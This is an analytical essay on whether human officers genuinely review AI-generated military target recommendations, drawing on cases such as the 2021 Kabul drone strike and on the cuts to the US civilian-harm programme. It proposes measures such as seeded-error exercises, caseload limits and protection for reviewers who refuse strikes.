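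Most of the claims about Talon Anvil come from former officials who spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check how the cell classified each strike. According to the *Times*, some pilots flying over Syria refused to bomb targets that the cell had chosen in crowded areas. These pilots were outside the cell, could see the ground for themselves, and did not depend on the cell's good opinion for their standing. Members of a close unit may find it much harder to notice the unit's habits, and harder still to refuse to follow them.

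### Confirmation bias in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed nearly 200 people outside the city's airport, and American forces were expecting another attack. They followed a white Toyota driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of an aid organisation, for about eight hours because they believed he was preparing a bomb.

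Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that November that errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, had caused the deaths. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. Intelligence had pointed to a white Toyota, and once the team had found one, ordinary acts such as loading containers into it looked like preparations for an attack. Said found no violation of the law of war. He recommended that strike cells adopt procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as assigning someone to challenge the team's conclusion.

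Nobody attributed the mistake to an AI recommendation, and the team had far longer than B.'s 20 seconds in Gaza. They watched for eight hours, but this did not help because they used the time to collect support for one explanation. Extra time helps test a target only if somebody asks what the scene would look like if the target were innocent. In this case, a man driving colleagues around a city and loading water would have looked much like what the team saw.

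### Whether delegation protects dissent

Armed forces differ in how much they delegate decisions. The US Army teaches "mission command", in which a commander sets out the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) keeps more control at the top, and its commanders share authority with political commissars and Communist Party committees. Delegation might encourage officers to speak up, since it depends on superiors trusting their subordinates' judgement.

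American doctrine offers some support for this. In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, called for "disciplined disobedience", meaning that subordinates should feel free to depart from a specific order to achieve its purpose. An officer who believed the purpose was to destroy missile launchers could refuse to bomb farm trucks and claim to be following the commander's intent. The principle is less helpful to an officer who thinks the launchers are real but the strike would kill too many civilians, unless the commander has made protecting civilians part of the purpose.

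Delegation can also remove a check. The captain of the Vincennes used "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless the commander objects. Crist found that this made the captain even more reliant on what his officers told him. Talon Anvil was a small cell with wide discretion, and the strongest reported objections came from people outside it.

Delegation clearly protects the ability to refuse when the person with authority can also see the evidence. The squad leader in Kirkuk who held his fire when he saw that a gunman was panicking did not have to persuade anyone. An analyst in a strike cell lacks that authority, so moving approval from a general to a major only changes whom the analyst must persuade. A major is closer in rank and probably in the same room, which should make objecting easier. But a major is also more likely than a distant general to share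 the cell's assumptions and its hurry.

Under centralised command, a request passes through several levels, which takes longer but gives more people a chance to spot a mistake. However, the person at the top sees less of the evidence, and juniors may learn to wait for instructions. The PLA's own newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, collected such criticism in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019).

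If those complaints are accurate, many Chinese officers would find it hard to reject a machine's recommendation on their own judgement. Their superiors might also prefer software to subordinates they don't trust. But Chinese military newspapers publish such criticism to push officers to improve, so it may exaggerate the problem. No public account appears to show how Chinese officers review AI target recommendations in practice. A party committee might make a bad strike much harder to approve, or its members might just sign off on one person's decision.

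The available cases suggest that delegating authority mainly speeds approval. It protects dissent only for those who receive the authority, so a force that wants its analysts to object has to give them some too.

### What AI adds to old habits

Officers misread evidence, signed off on unfinished work and avoided reviews long before they had AI target recommendations. Removing the software would not end these habits, but the software can make them more dangerous.

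AI greatly increases the number of target recommendations. Each target added to the queue widens the gap between what headquarters requires and what a staff can do, and makes it more tempting to sign without checking. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that armed forces which adopt AI will probably need more formal procedures to make it work, which may create unmanageable administrative complexity. Those procedures would also give the staff more requirements to sign off on.

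AI also attaches a score that looks objective. In Kabul the team built its own theory about the white Toyota, and a newcomer could at least have asked them how they had reached it. With AI, the reviewer sees a score of 90 percent before anyone has looked at the evidence, so confirmation bias can set in from the start. Anyone who objects is also in the position of the booster engineers, who had a well-founded worry but no number to counter the other side's case. And the recommendation may rest on a human mistake, as it reportedly did at Minab. The large screen on the Vincennes similarly displayed a sailor's error.

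The software also records approvals, but it is easy to read too much into that record. A modern system can record that an officer opened a folder at 14:02 and approved the target at 14:03, but not whether the officer doubted the target. The Vincennes tapes were also incomplete, though excellent by the standards of 1988. They showed what the radar had measured and which buttons many of the operators had pressed, but not what the captain and his two main advisers had done at their displays. The investigators had to rely on testimony for that, and much of the crew's testimony contradicted the data.

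Frequent approval may also weaken the judgement that review depends on. Ringquist and Thompson (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders and staffs who repeatedly defer to AI under time pressure lose practical wisdom, because people form their character through habit. Both teach at the US Army's staff school. They base the argument on Aristotle and offer no measurements, and they add that routinely ignoring a useful tool would also be a failing. Their concern is still reasonable, especially when the software is good, because an officer who approves several hundred correct recommendations in a row gets no practice at refusing one.

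## Testing whether a review is real

An inspector who visits a targeting cell will usually find a signature for every target, but officers can sign for work they haven't done. The inspector therefore has to find out whether the evidence could have changed the decision, by checking whether reviewers had the information, time and competence to judge the target and the freedom to refuse it, and then testing whether they catch mistakes.

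### What the records can show

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, and it can expose reviews that cannot have happened. If the imagery takes a minute to load and the officer approved the target after 20 seconds, the officer did not look at the imagery. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because the folder may have been open while the officer was on the phone. Averages can also mislead. An officer who spends one minute on each of nine targets and 91 minutes on the tenth averages ten minutes. An inspector should ask for the time spent on each case, and check whether doubtful targets took longer and whether reviews got shorter as the queue grew.

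A faster review may be just as good if software has taken over the slow part, but someone has to verify that it is. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, cite a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant used in an Army exercise cut the time needed to validate information about civilians in an area by 97 percent. They object that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

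A log of what the reviewer opened before approving is more useful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua recorded how long recruiters took and which information they uncovered about each job candidate. The same kind of log in a targeting cell could prove that nobody opened an image of the vehicles, and therefore that nobody checked whether they were farm trucks. It could not prove that an officer who opened the image understood it.

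The log also has to cover the whole review, including what the reviewer studied before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors assessed simulated patients and chose drug doses before seeing an AI recommendation. They stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Eye-tracking worked for half of the doctors, and it showed that they looked back at the patient's chart and monitor no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They had already studied the patient, so an inspector who counted only what they consulted afterwards would have mistaken many good decisions for careless ones.

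A written reason is good evidence of a real review if the officer could not have written it without opening the folder. "Meets criteria" fits any target, but an inspector can check "two launch tubes visible in the 06:40 image" against the image. An inspector can also search hundreds of approvals for the same sentence in minutes. But an officer may decide first and then find a specific reason to satisfy a future investigator.

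Records of who overrode whom show whether an objection has any effect. Suppose analysts objected to 40 targets in a month and the commander approved 38 of them. The analysts may be too cautious or the commander may not listen, and an inspector can tell only by re-examining the 40 targets. A month without objections is even harder to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, since people may keep quiet for fear of the consequences.

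Officers' fear that refusing a target will hurt their careers can be justified. In a laboratory experiment described by Frankfurt School and ESMT Berlin, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who overrode an AI recommendation, even when the override produced a better result. An inspector should therefore compare the later evaluations and postings of officers who refused targets with those of officers who did not.

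### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of recommendations that human reviewers reject, cannot by itself show whether they checked the recommendations, though it is tempting to use because any cell can calculate it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95 percent of the time. Officers could have reached that figure by carefully checking a good system's recommendations or by never checking them.

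Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 50 at random, and another rejects 50 after examining the evidence.

| | Rejects at random | Examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong targets caught, out of 50 | 2 or 3 | 40 |
| Wrong targets approved | 47 or 48 | 10 |
| Valid targets rejected | 47 or 48 | 10 |

The random reviewer rejects 5 percent of all recommendations and so catches 5 percent of the errors on average. The careful reviewer catches 80 percent of them, but the two look identical in a report that gives only the override rate.

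A commander who required a minimum override rate would make matters worse. If better software reduced the wrong recommendations to 10 in 1,000, a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall to 1 percent. A 5 percent requirement would then force that reviewer to reject 40 valid targets. Reviewers also reject some recommendations for reasons other than error, such as when two entries describe the same building or no aircraft is available.

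Frequent overriding can be a sign of poor judgement. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and could change their answer after seeing an AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, junior residents rejected its diagnosis in 20 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for senior residents. But the juniors' final diagnosis was right in only 8 of their 48 rejections, compared with 14 of 30 for the seniors. Across all the clinicians, two-thirds of the rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis.

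To tell the two reviewers in the table apart, an inspector needs a second team to re-examine a random sample of each reviewer's approved targets with better evidence, such as later imagery. In a sample of 200 approvals, about ten targets would be wrong if the reviewer were the random one, and about two if the reviewer were the careful one. The second team should not see the first reviewer's reasons or the system's score, because it may follow them. It should also examine some rejected targets, because otherwise a reviewer could do well by rejecting nearly everything.

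*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar audit for research work produced by AI. Companies would sample the output and record what kind of human review it received, how much AI assisted the review, how serious any defects were and how long they took to find. The delay matters a great deal in targeting, because an error does little harm if someone finds it an hour before the strike.

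### Seeded errors

Re-examination works only if the second team can find out the truth. Testers can avoid that problem by seeding errors. In an exercise, they place a recommendation they know is wrong among sound ones and see whether reviewers catch it.

Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 noted a similar suggestion for testing radar operators and industrial inspectors. Airports now routinely test screeners with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. The screener learns at once whether the threat was fake. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few fakes have to retrain.

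Even a modest number of seeded errors can expose a review that catches nothing. Suppose reviewers miss all 60 errors in an exercise. If their true catch rate were 5 percent, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, so an inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 5 percent. If the exercise had only ten errors and reviewers missed them all, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The estimate is also less precise when reviewers catch about half the errors. If they catch 30 of 60, the true rate is probably between about 37 and 63 percent.

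These figures hold only for the kinds of error in the test. Sixty pictures of farm trucks test only one kind of mistake, so the set should also include old records, wrong addresses and civilians whom the system has confused with militants. Obvious errors will make the reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 55 percent of the largest planted errors, 29 percent of the smallest and 44 percent overall. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

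The experts rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI was wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes noticing that a system has gone wrong from deciding whether to override it. A targeting exercise should measure both, by asking each reviewer privately what they believe before recording what they sign. If a cell's analysts notice 50 of 60 errors but refuse only ten targets, the main problem is that they approve targets they believe are wrong, which better training in spotting trucks would not fix.

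Errors should also be about as rare as they are in real work, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. The airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) put fake threats into 2.9 percent of bags. If one targeting recommendation in 20 is wrong, an exercise with 60 seeded errors needs 1,200 recommendations. At 15 minutes each, that is 300 hours, or 30 hours for each of ten reviewers. A commander may reasonably object to this, but an exercise in which half the recommendations are wrong would make everyone unusually alert.

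Judging individual reviewers takes still more test cases. Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 per screener were enough for a first indication of who was better. When the result has consequences for the screener, they recommend a stricter standard, which required an average of 214. A single exercise is therefore a poor basis for removing a lieutenant, though it can be used to judge the cell as a whole.

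### What an exercise cannot reproduce

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test instead of the error. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the fake images. About a third contained visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. When the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, 65 percent of images looked wrong, compared with 8 percent for bags. False target folders could have similar flaws if, for example, they all arrived without the usual intercepts.

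Buser and colleagues compared the airport tests with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes also caught more of the real items, but catch rates were lower for the real ones. A targeting cell that catches 80 percent of seeded errors should likewise not expect to catch 80 percent of its real errors.

The most realistic seeded errors are probably past recommendations that later proved wrong, provided the reviewers don't know the cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on known-wrong cases as well. The force would need separate cases for training and testing, because otherwise reviewers could pass the test by remembering the answers.

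An exercise also lacks the pressure of war. Nobody will die if a launcher escapes, and the colonel will be less tense. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a proper test has to cover the command structure and the pace of work as well as the software and its users. The organisers can add a queue, a deadline and an impatient commander, but passing is still weaker evidence that the review works than failing is that it doesn't. Officers who miss errors in a calm room are unlikely to catch more in a crisis, unless they did not take the exercise seriously.

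False targets must never enter a live strike process. An airport can run tests during normal work because a missed fake harms nobody, but in targeting, a missed fake is an approved attack on whatever stands at those coordinates. Labeling the entry as a test is not enough, because labels can get lost between systems, as when the 2019 remarks about the Minab site never reached the main target database. Officers who expected fakes might also dismiss a real warning as a test. The exercise needs its own network, with no connection to weapons or to the lists that real commanders use.

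### A test for rank

An ordinary seeded-error test doesn't show why a reviewer missed the error. To measure the effect of rank, an armed force could give the same wrong recommendation to two groups of teams and tell only one group that a named colonel supports the strike. If the teams that weren't told caught 60 percent of the errors and the teams that were told caught 40 percent, the colonel's support would have reduced the number of errors caught by a third.

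The organisers should assign teams at random and include valid targets in both groups, to see whether the endorsement changes approvals in general. Reviewers may reasonably defer to the colonel if they assume the colonel has seen better evidence, so the organisers should also tell the teams that the colonel has read only the summary. This removes most of that reason to defer. If the catch rate still falls, and reviewers privately say that the target is wrong, obedience is the most likely cause.

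The test needs many teams to give a reliable answer. Detecting a fall from 60 to 40 percent would take about 100 teams in each group if each team judged one error. With 30 teams in each, that gap could easily be due to chance. Having each team judge several errors, some with the endorsement and some without, would reduce the number needed, but a single unit would still struggle to run the test.

The organisers can use the same exercise to test the other causes of deference by telling some teams that the recommendation came from a human analyst and giving other teams an extra half hour.

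No experiment with human teams and AI advice appears to have tested a senior's endorsement in this way, though an unpublished one may exist. The closest is a study by Festor and colleagues. After each doctor had decided whether to stop one of the unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it. But a nurse does not outrank a doctor, and the doctors had already decided, so a colonel who speaks first could have a much larger effect.

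Other researchers have varied the source of bad advice but not the source's rank. Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. They told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to correct deliberately inaccurate marks. When a mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating if they believed an AI had given the original mark. A targeting exercise could use either design, with a colonel added as a source of the advice.

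The result could go either way. In four experiments with 1,701 people, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found that people followed unethical instructions more readily from a human supervisor than from an AI one, which suggests that a colonel's support would add to the machine's influence. But *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) found that people disregarded AI advice because they worried about how others would see them, and did worse as a result. In a unit that admires independent judgement, officers might reject sound recommendations to avoid looking dependent on a computer, which the test would also reveal because it includes valid targets.

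### Review after a strike

An investigator cannot rerun a strike with and without the colonel involved, so they have to rely on the records. The most useful record is the reviewer's own judgement, recorded before the reviewer saw the score or knew the commander's preference.

| Cause | Records that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Trust in the machine | The reviewer's first judgement was doubtful and changed once the score appeared, with no new evidence and no known preference from above |
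| Obedience to superiors | The reviewer recorded or messaged a doubt, then dropped it after learning what the commander wanted |
| Demand for speed | The reviewer opened the evidence when the queue was short and skipped it when the queue was long |

The investigator would also need to see the screen as the reviewer saw it, including any warnings, and to know who dismissed them. They would also need the messages, deadlines and staffing of that shift. Reconstructing the screen from the current database could mislead them if somebody has since corrected the record. Some cases will remain mixed, because a commander may ask for both a particular target and more speed in the same message.

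Current rules do not guarantee such records. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs, preserve the system's reasoning in human-readable form, and name one accountable person for every engagement that involves AI targeting. They read the existing directive as excluding decision-support software, and on that reading the directive would not impose these duties. An inspector should ask for the complete log of one past strike before assuming that Maven or any other system keeps what an investigation would need.

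Records also tend to be least complete for the quickest strikes. Ben Waldman and Michel Paradis, writing in Lawfare, cite a RAND study which found that dynamic and self-defence strikes often lacked an intelligence package and an estimate of civilian harm. The team that tracked civilian casualties in the campaign against the Islamic State received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones.

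Waldman and Paradis therefore propose an automatic, independent audit of every strike that bypasses the normal process, with a stricter audit the more steps the unit skipped. They point to an Israeli Supreme Court ruling that made a thorough investigation afterwards a condition of targeted killings. They argue that people take more care when they are certain someone will check. But an audit triggered only by skipped steps would miss a strike like the one at Minab if the target had passed every formal step based on an old record. Auditing a random sample of ordinary strikes would give the force some chance of finding such cases before a reporter does. The auditors should judge the folder as it stood before the attack, without knowing who died, because a reasonable decision can look reckless to someone who knows the result.

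Audits need staff, and the United States has been losing the people best placed to do them. Just Security reports that the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for its programme to reduce civilian harm by the end of 2024. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey. Talking Points Memo quotes former personnel who say that about 90 percent of the programme's work has gone, though Central Command refilled a few posts for the war with Iran. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the cuts have contributed to more civilian casualties.

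US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war. A random audit of 2 percent would cover 260 of them. If each target took 20 hours to audit, nine people working 40-hour weeks would need more than 14 weeks. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be a little over 1 percent, or about 150 wrong strikes.

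## Making refusal possible, and what it costs

If officers fail a seeded-error exercise, their commander has to change how they work. Some changes, such as limiting each reviewer's cases, need only an order, but making careers safer for those who object takes years. No armed force appears to have published a trial of any of these measures on AI target recommendations, so the evidence comes mostly from related work.

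### A limit on cases per reviewer

The first measure should be a limit on how many recommendations one reviewer may handle in a shift, because every other measure takes time that an overloaded officer doesn't have. The commander sets the limit, and any recommendations beyond it wait. A recommendation that nobody has reviewed must count as refused, or the limit will let targets through unchecked.

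Medicine has a precedent for limiting reviewers' workloads. US federal rules limit laboratory staff who screen cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or about five minutes a slide. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked screeners had missed cancers. In both smear screening and target review, a tired person looks for rare errors in a long series of images.

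Suppose a reviewer receives 60 recommendations in a shift but is allowed to handle only 40. If 90 percent are valid, 18 valid targets and two wrong ones wait until the next shift. If a third of those 18 move away in the meantime, the force misses six valid targets because of the limit. The commander can reduce that loss by putting launchers at the front of the queue and buildings at the back.

The limit fails if it becomes a quota, with officers rushing to reach 40. The laboratory rules forbid employers from using the maximum as a performance target, and a targeting cell needs the same rule. Staff can also evade a limit by entering five buildings as one target, or by renewing a "temporary" exemption every week.

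### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

Next, the commander can have analysts record their judgement before they see the system's confidence score. Talbert proposes showing analysts the recommendation first and the score only after they have made an initial judgement. This reduces the score's influence, but analysts still know that the system picked the vehicles. A stricter version would show them unlabelled images, including some of places the system did not recommend.

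In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, one of which had them record their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a commander who adopts them can expect complaints.

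Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the score is not enough if they can't go back to the evidence. People in the simulated drone campaign also answered first, but when the robot disagreed, they could no longer see the image and usually deferred to the robot. The imagery should therefore stay on the screen after the score appears.

If the first judgement adds two minutes to a 15-minute review, an officer on a ten-hour shift can handle 35 targets instead of 40. Officers may also stick to a wrong first answer and reject good advice. The first judgement becomes a formality if analysts enter "valid" for everything and wait for the score. They may also learn the score indirectly if the software sorts the queue by confidence.

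### Showing what else the target could be

Hiding the score does not help a commander consider options that the system never displayed, and neither does teaching the commander to be more sceptical. Talbert calls this problem the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the other targets, and the commander can only approve or refuse what is left.

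Talbert describes an exercise in which an AI watched a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the system moved that camera's feed down its list. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert does not offer this single anecdote as proof, but the analyst could correct the system only because the footage was still available.

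Talbert wants doctrine to require that systems show rival explanations. The screen might then show "missile launchers" beside "farm trucks", with the evidence for each. Talbert also wants challenging a target to take no more effort than approving it. A busy officer will approve a target if approving it takes one click and questioning it takes five.

Rival explanations take time to read, and too much disagreement can confuse people, as it did when the advice came from panels of AIs. Officers will also soon learn to ignore a line like "possible civilian vehicles, 3 percent" if the software attaches it to every entry. And if the same system writes both explanations from the same old record, the school will be missing from both.

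Analysts' statements of uncertainty are useful only if everyone understands them the same way. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the US civilian-harm programme and found that the Joint Staff had standardised confidence terms across its doctrine but had not set the confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that nobody had asked it to. That may be a fair reading of its instructions, but an analyst who reports "moderate confidence" still can't know whether that is enough for positive identification. A separate advisory from the Inspector General, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, deals with the subject, but the Pentagon has classified the final report.

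### Juniors speaking first

These changes to the screen do not help an analyst who has seen the farm trucks but is afraid to contradict a colonel. A commander can help by asking for views in reverse order of rank. Royal Navy courts-martial traditionally took votes from the most junior officer upwards, so that nobody could copy a senior colleague. US courts-martial go further and use secret written ballots.

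No experiment appears to have tested whether this order improves target review. The obedience research gives some reason to expect a benefit, since people resist authority more readily when someone else has objected first. But the machine's recommendation comes before even the most junior officer speaks, so the commander still has to weaken any cascade by asking what each officer saw.

Hearing from five officers for a minute each takes five minutes, which is feasible for a planned target but impossible for some urgent ones. The practice becomes a formality when everyone knows what the commander wants before the meeting starts. Officers will also raise fewer objections if the commander shows impatience at the first one. Short written notes, collected before anyone speaks, are harder to influence.

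### Advisers whom the commander does not control

Some objections need to come from people whose careers don't depend on the approving commander. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting practice a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike may still anger a government whose support a peace settlement needs, or turn local people against the force that relies on them for intelligence.

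An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, proposes that legal officers ask the commander five set questions before an AI-recommended strike. The first is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The last is what the commander would ask if they had ten more seconds. A fixed script makes a hard question routine, so the lawyer can ask it without seeming hostile.

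The article also shows how little time such an adviser may have. In its opening scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target recommended by an ally's system, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds. That leaves six seconds for each of the script's five questions, so the legal officer could use the script only by settling most of the answers beforehand.

The article also proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. Naming the data's origin would help, because a commander may not know that it came from an ally. But reading the score aloud would anchor everyone in the room before they had judged the evidence, which Talbert wants to prevent.

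### What happened to the US civilian-harm programme

The United States built a larger version of this check. After years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. Under the plan, the Pentagon placed specialists in the major commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), some of these staff challenged proposed strikes as a "red team", a group whose job is to argue against a proposal.

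By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives. The DoD Office of Inspector General gives both numbers in different parts of its report. That month, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed closing the centre or cutting it heavily. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the programme had largely stopped anyway.

| Part of the programme | Before the proposals | Afterwards |
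|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Met seven times in two years | No meeting between December 2024 and the end of the inspectors' work in September 2025 |
| Database of civilian harm | Due to enter use in October 2025 | The Army ended its funding |
| Army red-team school | Ran its first course in 2023 | The Army stopped funding the instructors |
| Civilian Protection Center | 40 staff | 9 staff |

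The staff figures come from *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The inspectors also found that many specialists in the commands had left or moved to other jobs. One official said the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly. People abandoned the check because its future was uncertain, so nobody had to abolish it.

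The programme had problems before the cuts, so full funding would not have guaranteed a working system on time. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not say which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, with less than a year left. Commands reported their own progress in a tracking tool that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. Testers found the database unusable.

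The Pentagon says it is obeying the law. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told the inspectors that it had named the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors rejected this, because the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and gives the centre specific tasks. An office of nine people can meet a legal requirement to exist and still be unable to challenge many strikes. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, told Turse that the Pentagon kept part of the programme mainly so it could claim to follow the law.

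Bryant, who lost his job in the cuts and has reason to be angry, called the inspectors' report a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, by contrast, suggested to Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and not from an attempt to end the programme (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). The lost staff and ended funding make that hard to accept as the whole explanation.

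Senior commanders had asked to keep the programme. Early in 2025 Hegseth gave them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or close everything. Nine commands chose the first, and two rejected all three. Central Command, which wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists, warned in a memo that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". The command had one specialist left when the war with Iran began. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg put the original team at ten, perhaps because some of the 16 posts were empty.

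These memos are useful evidence because they come from commanders responsible for fighting, who said the specialists made their forces more effective. But the commanders were defending their own staff, and they did not say how many bad strikes the specialists had stopped. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measure the plan's effects. The Pentagon did not agree, so supporters had little data to show when the programme came under threat.

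The casualty figures can't fill that gap. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in the Yemen campaign of spring 2025, but the cuts were only beginning then, and Defense One reports that two strikes caused most of the deaths. The number of US operations also changed from year to year. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security staff said the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target. Any of these changes could have affected the figures.

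In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. One defence official told Defense One that the programme would be "dead" without the senior commanders. Their dissent is encouraging, but a programme meant to protect people who challenge strikes should not need four-star officers to save it. The law that created the centre did not stop the cuts. The centre would be more durable if the defence secretary could not remove its staff and money alone.

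### Protection and credit for a justified refusal

An adviser can object without much personal risk only while their post is secure. An ordinary analyst has even less protection. US law forbids reprisals against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but raising a doubt about a blurred image may not count as reporting wrongdoing. An annoyed colonel can also give the analyst a slightly weaker evaluation.

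The US Navy already protects one kind of refusal. In high-risk training, any student or instructor who fears for someone's safety can call a "training time out", and the exercise stops until the instructors deal with the problem. A targeting cell could similarly let any reviewer pause a planned strike for a fixed period, such as 20 minutes, while a second officer checks the evidence. The reviewer would only have to say what needs checking, such as whether the vehicles are farm trucks, without having to prove that they are.

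Protection can greatly change an officer's incentives. In the earlier illustration, an analyst who saw a 10 percent chance of error had a 1 in 200 chance of being blamed for approving the strike and was certain to be blamed for delaying it. Suppose audits trace half of all mistaken strikes to the reviewer, and the commander blames the analyst for only one delay in ten. The chance of blame is then 5 percent for approving and 10 percent for objecting. A self-interested analyst would object if blame for a wrong strike were more than twice as bad as blame for a delay. In the earlier case, it had to be more than 200 times as bad.

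Commanders should judge a refusal by what the reviewer could see at the time. If they praise only officers who later prove right, everyone else will wait for certainty before refusing. But rewarding officers for the number of refusals would do the same harm as a minimum override rate. Protecting reviewers who refuse will let some real launchers escape, since a few pauses will turn out to be mistakes. The protection has decayed if the right to pause is still in the manual but nobody has used it for a year, even though audits keep finding errors.

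### Training, and whom to train

Training takes the longest to reach a whole force, and it should come after protection for those who object. Teaching lieutenants to object before they are protected may only get the bravest ones into trouble.

The US programme offers two models of training. One is the Army's reopened red-team school, whose first course lasted about six weeks. The other is Joint Special Operations Command's own training on cognitive bias, which it built into mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. Rehearsals seem more promising than a classroom, because officers can practise raising objections with the people they will work alongside. The inspectors reported that the training took place but not whether it changed anyone's decisions.

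Training did not help students in the NASA experiment notice what the machine left out, so it can't replace displaying rival explanations. Commanders need training too, because they must learn to recognise a hesitant remark as a possible objection and ask what is behind it. Training becomes a formality when units report attendance and nobody tests performance.

### Whether judgement belongs in the design

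Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks this approach puts human judgement in the wrong place. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he argues that overriding a system case by case is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because people are rushed and tired and have no more information than the system does.

Santoro gives the example of a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. A soldier judges the van by its movements, its timing and how it differs from local traffic. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can put them in a model. If the situation is too new for the model, a stressed soldier is unlikely to do better. Either way, someone must choose between the risk of missing an attacker and the risk of killing a family. Santoro wants senior people to make that choice in advance, in doctrine and in the system's settings,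 and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

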